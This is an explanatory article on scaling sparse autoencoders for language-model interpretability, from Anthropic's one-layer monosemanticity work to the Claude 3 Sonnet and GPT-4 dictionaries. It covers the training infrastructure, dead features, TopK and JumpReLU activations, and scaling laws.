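# Scaling sparse dictionary learning from small models to frontier language models

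## Sparse dictionaries and the move from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for rewriting data as weighted sums of a few elements from a large learned set, the dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, apply these methods to the internal numbers of language models. They hope that each element of the dictionary will match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method gave readable results on a very small model in 2023. Scaling it to the large models that people use requires far bigger dictionaries and far more computing power.

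### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, whose internal vector is usually several times longer than the residual stream vector. Each entry in that internal vector is a neuron.

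Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them less useful as units of study, even though a researcher can record each one and switch it off. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer who sees it active learns very little about what the model is doing.

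The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, reduced "linear" to two properties in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*: the model combines concepts by adding their vectors, and it represents a concept more intensely by making its vector longer. The familiar example is the old word-vector result that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". An underlying feature is a concept that the model itself represents in this way, whether or not anyone has found it.

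The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has use for many more concepts than that. But high-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of almost perpendicular directions. A network can use those, though reading one direction then picks up a little of every other active one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that the underlying features must be sparse, with few active at a time, or this interference cancels the gain from the extra directions. Features of text seem to be sparse in this way. Arabic script, for instance, makes up 0.13% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model.

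If this picture is right, the meaningful directions in activation space don't line up with its axes, which are the individual neurons, and there are more of these directions than the space has dimensions. Mathematicians call a complete list of such directions overcomplete.

An alternative is to train a model that has no superposition. Anthropic tried this and gave it up, partly because of a small counterexample. Take a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each followed by its own distinct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the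 lower loss even though the model has no superposition. So Bricken and colleagues left the model as it was and looked for the directions afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

An activation contains fewer numbers than there are directions whose strengths must be inferred, so many combinations of directions would fit it. Researchers therefore look for a sparse combination, one with very few active directions. Because the exact version of this search is NP-hard, they approximate it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that they train on activations from a fixed language model, the subject model. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to more powerful algorithms because it can handle billions of training examples and is about as simple as the subject model's own MLP layers. A stronger algorithm might find structure that the subject model cannot use.

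An SAE has a fixed number of features, F, which is its dictionary size. Each feature has a strength on every token and a direction. In the form that Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder first computes the strengths from the activation **x**:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a learned vector of weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. That replacement is what leaves most features inactive. The decoder then adds up the directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector **b**:

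$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to lower a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the feature strengths.

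In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. The encoder weights equal these directions, and the offsets are zero. For the activation (−3, −4), the encoder's three products are −3, −4 and 5. The ReLU turns the first two into zeros, and the decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3, −4). The reconstruction is perfect, although the dictionary has more features than the activations have dimensions. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.5, all of it from the penalty.

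If the first underlying feature is present at strength 3 and the third at strength 5, their sum is (0, −4), and the encoder's products are 0, −4 and 3.2. The SAE therefore gives the first feature a strength of 0 and the third a strength of 3.2. It returns (−1.92, −2.56), with a squared error of 5.76 and a loss of 6.08. The correct strengths would have given a loss of only 0.8, but this encoder cannot produce them because the two directions overlap. Directions can overlap far less in thousands of dimensions, which is why real SAEs can handle many features at once.

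The factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of the decoder vector, prevents training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, training could halve the third feature's strength to 2.5 and double its vector to (−1.2, −1.6), which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve the penalty. With it, the product of strength and length is 5 either way. In 2023 Anthropic had instead prevented this by forcing every decoder vector to length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) describes the new penalty as probably the most important change to the team's training method since then. Both versions still bias strengths downwards, an effect researchers call shrinkage. In the one-feature case above, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.95, slightly below the true 5.

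Two numbers summarise a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Normalised error is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than predicting the average.

### Towards Monosemanticity

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, studied a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion MLP activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, or up to 256 per neuron. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features.

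One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic text accounts for 81% of the tokens on which it is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. No single neuron matches the feature. The neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons. When the researchers held the feature at its maximum, the model's output shifted toward Arabic script.

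Hand-picked cases prove little about the other features, so one author scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. On a scale that ran to 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The gap is large, but it comes from a single annotator and only 162 units. A control experiment tested whether the SAE was picking up patterns in the text rather than in the model. The team shuffled the model's weights and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE found many features for single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

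The dictionary was incomplete. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with reconstructions from the 4,096-feature SAE, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. A dictionary of 131,072 features kept 94.5%. Larger dictionaries also continued to reveal new, rarer features, and existing features split into finer versions. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while the 4,096-feature dictionary had three. Even 131,072 features, or 256 per neuron, did not capture everything in a layer of 512 neurons, which was a problem for anyone planning to apply the method to a frontier model.

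### The two doubts

The first doubt was about compute. Bricken and colleagues considered an MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, with 100 features for each neuron. That makes a million features, each with 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, or about 20 billion parameters for one layer. Many of the features would also be rare, so the SAE might have to train on a substantial fraction of the subject model's training text. They thought it plausible that training the SAE could take more compute than training the model had.

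The second doubt was whether large models work in the same way. A one-layer model is a favourable case because its features act on the output almost directly, with no later layers to transform them. The authors conceded that this might make their results less likely to carry over to deeper models. They took some comfort from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which had applied SAEs to somewhat larger models.

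Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". The company was treating the second doubt as more or less settled, though its team had only preliminary results on larger models.

### How Anthropic ranked the problem

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* are informal notes that the team asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) opens with dictionary learning as a way to tackle superposition, and it appeared five months before the one-layer paper. The January 2024 issue, *Circuits Updates* (2024), reports applying the method to the MLPs of an eight-layer transformer. The last layer looked much like the one-layer model, while the middle layers seemed to hold more abstract features, such as one for descriptions of conflict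 between people. The same issue mentions preliminary features from models with billions of parameters, many of which respond to one concept across several languages.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) then focused on engineering. The February issue discussed features that die during the training of very wide SAEs. The April issue described a new training recipe, which had worked for dictionaries with single-digit millions of features, and a first study of how loss falls as compute increases. By then the team had 17 members, and it estimated that perhaps 50 people worldwide, including them, worked full time on this kind of interpretability.

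Looking back on the ranking in July 2024, Olah wrote that a year earlier superposition would have come first on a list of the field's open problems, perhaps followed by scalability, with superposition in attention layers a distant third. By scalability Olah meant getting from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model, not the expense of training large SAEs. That expense fits better under the first problem, as part of dealing with superposition in a model of realistic size. On this reading, the work on Claude 3 Sonnet addressed the first problem on the list.

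### The design of the Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Anthropic's website on 21 May 2024. The paper reached arXiv only in May 2026, so a 2026 date on it does not mean newer experiments. *Scaling Monosemanticity* says that scaling SAEs had been "a major priority" for the team since the one-layer paper. The team studied Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model that Anthropic had released in March 2024. They used the fine-tuned version that customers were using.

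The team took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, whereas the 2023 work had used an MLP. The residual stream is narrower than the MLP's internal vector, so an SAE trained on it takes less compute to train and run. Using the stream should also reduce a problem the team calls cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each represent part of one feature. An SAE on a single MLP would capture only that layer's part, but the residual stream contains the sum of what all earlier layers have written to it. The team chose the halfway point because it expected to find abstract features there, as it had in the eight-layer model.

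Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, which they call the 1M, 4M and 34M dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. The largest has 256 times as many features as the largest dictionary of 2023, though many of its features were dead. For all three, they rescaled the activations to a standard size and used a penalty weight λ of 5. They used a scaling-law analysis to decide how long to train the 34M dictionary.

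In each of the three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which for the 34M dictionary is less than one feature in 100,000. A person can read through a description of that length, and the paper reports clear success with the features themselves. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, but the SAEs do not show what the remaining variance, up to 35%, contains.

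Templeton and colleagues did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, left the units off certain plots, and used a simplified tokenizer, for reasons of safety and competition. The missing model size matters most for the question of scale. An SAE's parameter count is roughly twice the product of its dictionary size and the activation width, so without that width outsiders cannot work out how large the three SAEs were or how many features they had per dimension. They also cannot use the paper to check the concern from 2023 that a dictionary might take more compute to train than the model it describes.

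## What it takes to train a dictionary of millions of features

The cost of the Sonnet dictionaries is not public, but OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire have published enough about their own runs to show what such work involves. Engineers run the subject model over a large body of text, save and shuffle its activations, divide the SAE among many processors, and train it. Small SAEs need little of this. Strad's *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, which draws on a recorded discussion among Anthropic's researchers, reports that the team's earlier SAEs ran on a single GPU, the kind of processor that does most AI computation. When the team moved to commercial models, it had to spread each SAE over many GPUs.

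### Running the model and saving its activations

The best public account of the first stage is Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. It describes how Goodfire's engineers collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a naive speed, the job would have taken 347 days, so the engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models quickly.

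Much of the speed came from running the model on text that Goodfire had prepared beforehand. A model must generate tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it, but it can process many tokens of existing text at once. Training an SAE requires only the activations, so the model didn't need to generate any text during collection.

SGLang gets its speed partly by packing unrelated documents into one batch and cutting long documents into pieces, so the activations come out jumbled. Goodfire's engineers attached a small record to each batch so they could trace every activation back to its token. They also kept disk writes from holding up the model. The GPU copies each batch of activations into a spare area of its own memory and continues running, while one background process moves the copy to ordinary memory and another writes it to disk.

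With this set-up, one node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten nodes can process 3 billion tokens in just under six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. (An uncompressed activation would need 14,336 bytes, because Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 dimensions and each number takes two bytes.) A company can afford this, but 3 billion tokens is a modest amount. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, whose activations would fill 440 terabytes at the same size per token.

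### Shuffling

Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and usually concern the same subject. A batch of consecutive activations would give the SAE a very skewed sample, so engineers shuffle the data first. Shuffling becomes awkward when the data is too large to fit in memory.

Anthropic discussed the problem in a June 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. According to a summary of the post in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com, the team had to shuffle 100 terabytes of activations, and its first method reread the entire dataset for every chunk of shuffled output. If each chunk held 100 gigabytes, the method would read the dataset 1,000 times, for a total of 100 petabytes. This repeated reading explains why the job came to take days.

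The team replaced this with a shuffle in several passes. In a simple two-pass version, the first pass reads the data once and writes each activation to a random one of 1,000 files. The second pass loads each file into memory, shuffles it and writes it out. This reduces the total data read to 200 terabytes, and larger datasets can go through more passes. Anthropic evidently needed to handle larger datasets, since one of its job advertisements lists a pipeline for collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations among its representative projects.

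### The arithmetic of training

Let *d* be the width of the activation and *F* the dictionary size. The encoder and the decoder each contain *d* × *F* weights. Multiplying an activation by either one takes a multiplication and an addition per weight, or 2*dF* operations. A training step of the kind OpenAI used involves six products of this size for each token:

1. The encoder computes the feature strengths.
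2. The decoder computes the reconstruction.
3. Training works out how to change the decoder weights.
4. It works out how the error depends on each feature's strength.
5. It uses that to work out how to change the encoder weights.
6. It works out how to change a learned vector that the SAE subtracts from the activation before encoding.

The total is 12*dF* operations per token. Some designs, including Anthropic's for Sonnet, have no such vector to subtract and can skip the sixth product.

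In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, so these estimates assume 8,192. The autoencoder would then have 262 billion parameters, more than GPT-3's 175 billion, even though it describes a single point in GPT-4. Training would take 12 × 8,192 × 16 million operations per token, or about 1.6 trillion, and about 6.3 × 10²² operations for the whole run.

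The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. On these assumptions, the dictionary took roughly 0.3% as much compute. This is far less than some feared in 2023, when they thought an SAE might need more compute than its subject model. But Gao and colleagues did not have the compute to train the dictionary until its error stopped falling, and the 0.3% covers only one layer. Training such dictionaries for a hundred layers would take about 30% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

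### Sparse computation and large batches

The estimate above assumes that the SAE does every multiplication, including those by zero. In practice, at most a few hundred features are active on a token, and the other 16 million contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Once the encoder has found the active features, the remaining five products need only those features' weights. The encoder product must be dense because it determines which features are active.

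Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines to exploit this. In theory, these routines cut the arithmetic by up to a factor of six, which would bring the worked example down to about 10²² operations. Arithmetic is only part of the running time, though, and the team found that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

Memory was the other constraint. For every weight, their training method also stores two running averages for the optimiser and a smoothed copy of the weight. At four bytes per number and the assumed width, that comes to about 4.2 terabytes. The encoder's outputs for one batch, at two bytes each, take up about as much again. Since a typical GPU of the time held 80 gigabytes, the team split the job 512 ways.

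Engineers often split a deep language model by giving each GPU a few of its layers. An SAE has only two layers, so Gao and colleagues instead divided the features of each layer among the GPUs. The GPUs must then exchange data at every step to determine which features are the most active overall. This communication is slow, so it is more efficient to do it rarely, with a lot of computation in between.

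Large batches reduce the number of training steps. Earlier SAE work typically used 2,048 or 4,096 tokens per step, while OpenAI used 131,072 for most of its experiments. At that size, 40 billion tokens take about 305,000 steps, compared with almost 10 million at 4,096. Batch size affected how low the error got on a limited compute budget, but it made little difference when the team trained SAEs until their error levelled off, provided the other settings suited the batch size.

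OpenAI's choices of layer and context length also affect what the dictionary can contain. The team took activations five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, later than Anthropic's halfway point in Sonnet, and gave the model only 64 tokens of context at a time. They acknowledge that this may be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

### Why features die

A dead feature uses as much compute as a live one in the encoder's dense product but contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Dead features also make reported dictionary sizes misleading, as a comparison of the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries shows.

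| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 1M | 1.05 million | about 2% | 1.03 million |
| Sonnet 4M | 4.2 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| Sonnet 34M | 33.6 million | about 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 16M | 16 million | 7% | 14.9 million |

The percentages of dead features for Sonnet come from Templeton and colleagues, and the GPT-4 figure comes from Gao and colleagues. The largest Sonnet dictionary has eight times as many features as the 4M dictionary but only about four times as many live ones. It also has fewer live features than a GPT-4 dictionary half its size.

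Features die because they start out pointing in more or less random directions. A new feature's early activations tend to make the reconstruction worse, and they also increase the L1 penalty, so both terms of the loss push the feature's strength down. In February 2024 Anthropic described the penalty killing features before they find a useful direction as "a constant struggle". Once a feature's input to the ReLU is negative on every token, its output is always zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so ordinary training can't revive it.

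The first remedy was resampling, which Anthropic used in the one-layer work. At intervals during training, resampling gives each dead feature new weights that point toward activations the SAE reconstructs badly. But in January 2024 Anthropic reported that more than half the features in very large SAEs could easily end up dead even with resampling, and it proposed a replacement called ghost gradients.

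Ghost gradients give dead features a training signal. The SAE first reconstructs the activation, leaving some error. A second pass uses only the dead features and replaces the ReLU with an exponential function, whose output and gradient are always positive. Training scales the output of this pass to half the size of the error and adds the mismatch between the two to the loss, so that dead features move toward reconstructing what the live ones miss. The method roughly doubles the compute, which is still worthwhile if more than half the dictionary would otherwise be dead.

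Anthropic used ghost gradients only briefly. A month later the team reported that a bug had been applying them to every feature at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot in one-layer models, but first experiments on larger ones showed little difference. By March Anthropic had changed enough other parts of its training that several earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful gains. This seems typical of the period, when researchers found fixes by trial and error and often could not say why they worked.

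Two methods that need less compute stayed in use longer. The first starts each feature with its encoder weights pointing along its decoder direction. The feature then responds to the same pattern that it writes, so its first activations are more likely to improve the reconstruction. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted this. OpenAI also added an auxiliary loss, similar to ghost gradients, that trains a few hundred dead features, typically the 512 with the highest encoder outputs, to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave. This adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses encoder outputs that were already computed. Without any remedies, up to 90% of the features died in OpenAI's tests.

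Anthropic's reported rates of dead features don't quite agree. In April 2024 it reported that fewer than 1% of features were dead under its new recipe, which used no resampling or ghost gradients and raised the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5% of training. A month later, 35% of the features in the 4M Sonnet dictionary were dead by the same 10-million-token test, although the dictionary's size was within the range where the recipe had worked. Templeton and colleagues cite the April recipe for their method and say only that they expect better training to reduce the number of dead features.

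One possible cause, raised in the April note, is that the error at the very start of training grows with dictionary size, which might cause trouble in large SAEs. Some of the "dead" features may also just be rare. A feature that activates on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens. But rarity is unlikely to explain over a third of a 4M dictionary. The L1 penalty isn't a sufficient explanation either, since Gao and colleagues found few dead features in their own comparison SAEs that used it. The death rate probably depends heavily on the subject model, the dictionary size and the length of training, so a figure from one set-up is a poor guide to another.

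### Replacing the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty controls sparsity indirectly. Researchers choose its weight λ, train the SAE, and only then find out how many features are active. The penalty also causes shrinkage. Two replacements address both problems in different ways.

OpenAI used TopK, which keeps the *k* largest feature strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. Researchers set L0 directly by choosing *k*, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error, with no penalty that shrinks the strengths. JumpReLU instead gives each feature a threshold, θ, and sets strengths below it to zero while leaving those above it unchanged.

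Suppose the encoder outputs 0.2, 0.9 and 5 for three features, and only the last two are real. An ordinary ReLU can remove the 0.2 by subtracting an offset of 0.5 from every output, but this also shrinks the real values to 0.4 and 4.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 returns 0.9 and 5. TopK returns the same values with *k* set to 2, but it loses the 0.9 with *k* set to 1 and keeps the 0.2 with *k* set to 3. TopK's weakness is that it gives every token exactly *k* features, whether the token is a comma or the crucial word in a proof, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal. Still, TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with dictionary size.

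JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary, but it is harder to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect but occasionally switches a feature on or off abruptly, so the ordinary gradient is no use for adjusting thresholds. Training therefore uses an artificial gradient when a feature's strength is close to its threshold.

Anthropic's recipe of January 2025 took JumpReLU from work by Google DeepMind and combined it with two other terms:

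$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\!\big(4 f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The tanh function rises quickly from 0 and levels off at 1. For a decoder vector of length 1, the penalty is 0.999λ_S at a strength of 1 and practically the same at a strength of 5, so it comes close to counting the active features. Anthropic had tried a tanh penalty with ordinary ReLU SAEs a year earlier and dropped it. Those SAEs reconstructed well, but they had too many features that were active on more than 10% of tokens, and the features were much harder to interpret. The January 2025 note does not explain what made the penalty usable this time.

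The last term adds a very small penalty for inactive features (λ_P is 0.000003), which gives them a training signal even when they don't activate. Anthropic calls it extremely helpful against dead features but gives no percentages. The recipe also sets the encoder's offsets so that about 10,000 features are active on each token at the start, compared with fewer than 300 in the finished Sonnet dictionaries. The sparsity penalty then rises slowly from zero throughout training, so every feature has many chances to learn a direction before the penalty becomes large.

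### One wide dictionary or every layer

The Sonnet and GPT-4 projects devoted their resources to a single point in the model. A wide dictionary there can list many concepts, but it cannot show how earlier layers computed them or what later layers do with them. Other teams have used similar resources to cover the whole model with smaller dictionaries.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) consists of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model family, and selected layers of the 27-billion version. Together they have more than 30 million features, an average of about 75,000 each. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, roughly the worked example's figure for a single dense 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, several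 hundred times Goodfire's 33 terabytes.

*Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, extended this to the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. Google DeepMind built it even though its interpretability team had given SAE research a lower priority earlier that year.

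Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) covered every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet, with a cross-layer transcoder of up to 30 million features in total. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for a step of the model's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A single feature can therefore represent something that separate SAEs would have to learn again at each layer.

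Each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In an 18-layer model with equal numbers of features at each layer, a feature has one encoder vector and an average of 9.5 decoder vectors. An SAE feature has only two vectors in total, so the same number of features needs more than five times as many parameters here. This ratio grows as models get deeper.

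## How loss depends on compute, dictionary size and sparsity

A team with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger dictionary and a longer training run, and estimate how much ten times the compute would improve the result. Language model developers do this with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs and extrapolated to a large one. Anthropic applied scaling laws to SAEs in April 2024, and OpenAI published its own for SAEs trained on GPT-4's activations that June.

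### Anthropic's sweep and the Sonnet runs

Anthropic's case study used the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The team varied the number of features and the number of training steps, and kept the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed. Compute per token is proportional to the number of features, so total compute is proportional to features × steps. For example, training 65,536 features for 400,000 steps takes the same compute as training 131,072 for 200,000 steps or 262,144 for 100,000. Among runs that use the same compute, the one with the lowest loss is compute-optimal.

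Anthropic measured the training loss, which was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. It had no definitive measure of a dictionary's quality, but found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable features and fewer dead ones. The trends looked similar with other weightings of the two terms. The team warned that the link between loss and usefulness was imperfect and might not hold at sufficient scale.

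Templeton and colleagues used the same kind of analysis to plan the Sonnet dictionaries. With the best split between features and training steps, loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about the same percentage. The best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. With 100 times the compute, the best dictionary would be more than ten times as large and trained for less than ten times as many steps. The best learning rate fell as compute rose, and the team extended this trend to choose a narrow range of learning rates for the larger runs.

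Templeton and colleagues describe the trends without giving exponents, so other groups can copy the procedure but not its results. The split of compute between features and training steps is also somewhat uncertain, because the sweep used one learning rate throughout, although the best rate turned out to depend on the compute budget. Anthropic acknowledged that tuning all the hyperparameters together might change the trends. The analysis also counted dead features towards dictionary size, and they made up most of the 34M dictionary.

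### OpenAI's laws for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues measured normalised error alone. For SAEs trained to reach the lowest error on a given budget, they found:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The constant 0.09 is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove if the formula is right. The other term is the reducible loss.

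At a billionth of GPT-4's training compute, the reducible part of the error is 0.32 and the total error is 0.41. With 10,000 times as much compute, or a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, these fall to 0.15 and 0.24. Halving the reducible part takes about 3,800 times the compute (2 raised to the power 1/0.084). If the curve held far beyond the data, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 0.15.

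The team also trained SAEs until their error stopped falling, which shows what a dictionary of a given size can achieve when compute is no constraint. For n features, of which k are active on each token, the fit was:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

For n = 32,768 and k = 32, which are within the range that OpenAI tested, the logarithms are 10.40 and 3.47. The first exponent is −1.29, which gives a reducible part of 0.276, and the second is −1.61, which gives a floor of 0.199. The predicted error is their sum, about 0.47. Doubling the dictionary size lowers the reducible part to 0.246 and does not change the floor, so the predicted error falls to about 0.45.

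With k fixed, the formula becomes a power law in n plus a constant. The table gives its values for three settings of k.

| Active features (k) | Power of n | Floor | Error at 32,768 features | Error at 65,536 features | Growth in n that halves the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.163 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 71 times |
| 128 | −0.221 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 23 times |
| 512 | −0.279 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 12 times |

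Larger dictionaries help more when more features are active, but lowering the error by allowing more active features takes much less compute than enlarging the dictionary. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, going from 32 active features to 128 lowers the error as much as making the dictionary about nine times larger. However, someone interpreting a token must then read four times as many features. The law also holds only while k, the number of active features, is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the width of the activation.

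The joint law's floor stays between 0.16 and 0.20 for every k from 32 to 512, while the compute law's floor is 0.09. Adding a floor substantially improved both kinds of fit, which is good evidence that the curve bends. The floor's height is much less certain, because both estimates come from extending a curve well past the last measurement, and a small change in the curve's shape changes the estimate a lot.

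The compute needed to train to convergence grows faster than the dictionary. On GPT-4, the number of tokens required grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the dictionary size. A dictionary ten times larger therefore needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, and each token takes ten times as much compute, so total compute rises about 45-fold. Gao and colleagues describe the individual fits behind this exponent as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates. They also expect the trend to break eventually, because if the number of tokens keeps growing more slowly than the number of features, the training data per feature shrinks towards zero.

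### Larger subject models

The GPT-4 laws describe one language model, and newer models keep getting larger, so Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models with GPT-4's design, the smallest using about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. With k fixed at 32, larger subject models needed more features to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse, so each doubling of the dictionary helped less.

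This result suggests that a dictionary size that worked on an earlier model may not work on a larger one. However, a large model presumably represents more concepts on each token, so 32 active features may be too few for it. The experiment does not show how the comparison would look if k grew with the subject model.

### Why lower error can mislead

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had a more basic objection to their own compute law. Prediction loss is a sensible measure of a language model because people train the model for its predictions, but they train an SAE for its features and have little use for the reconstructions. Gao and colleagues also argue that comparing reconstruction error across dictionary sizes is unfair, because a larger dictionary has a looser information bottleneck.

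Identifying one feature out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, while identifying one out of 16.8 million takes 24. At the same k, the choice of active features can therefore carry more information about the activation in the larger dictionary, which could reach a lower error even if its features were no more meaningful. An infinitely large dictionary could have a feature for every possible direction. One active feature would then reconstruct any activation perfectly, but the dictionary would reveal no structure.

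Anthropic's combined loss has a different weakness in that the number of features active on each token (L0) can change substantially while the loss barely changes. Anthropic reports cases in which halving the dictionary and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%, so there were fewer features to examine on each token. OpenAI avoids this by fixing the number of active features, so a lower error at the same dictionary size is a clear improvement.

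The penalty weight also strongly affects sparsity and error. In one set of SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, raising the weight from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9 and raised normalised error from 0.10 to 0.25. Anthropic notes that losses with different weights are not comparable, and it chose the weight that gave the most useful features. Neither company's scaling law therefore directly measures how many underlying features a dictionary has found.

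### What could produce the power law

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a model that connects the two. They rank underlying features from most to least common and treat training as a decision about how many SAE features to assign to each. If underlying feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and has mᵢ SAE features assigned to it, the total loss is:

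$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L(m_i)$$

L(m) is the loss on one underlying feature when m SAE features represent it.

In the simplest case, an underlying feature is either absent or present at one fixed strength. One SAE feature captures it, so a second adds nothing. The best dictionary of n features therefore contains the n most common underlying features. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that rarer concepts in Sonnet tend to require larger dictionaries.

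Suppose also that frequency falls as i to the power −(1 + α). The underlying features that the dictionary misses then contribute a loss proportional to n to the power −α, so a power law in the frequency of concepts produces a power law in the loss.

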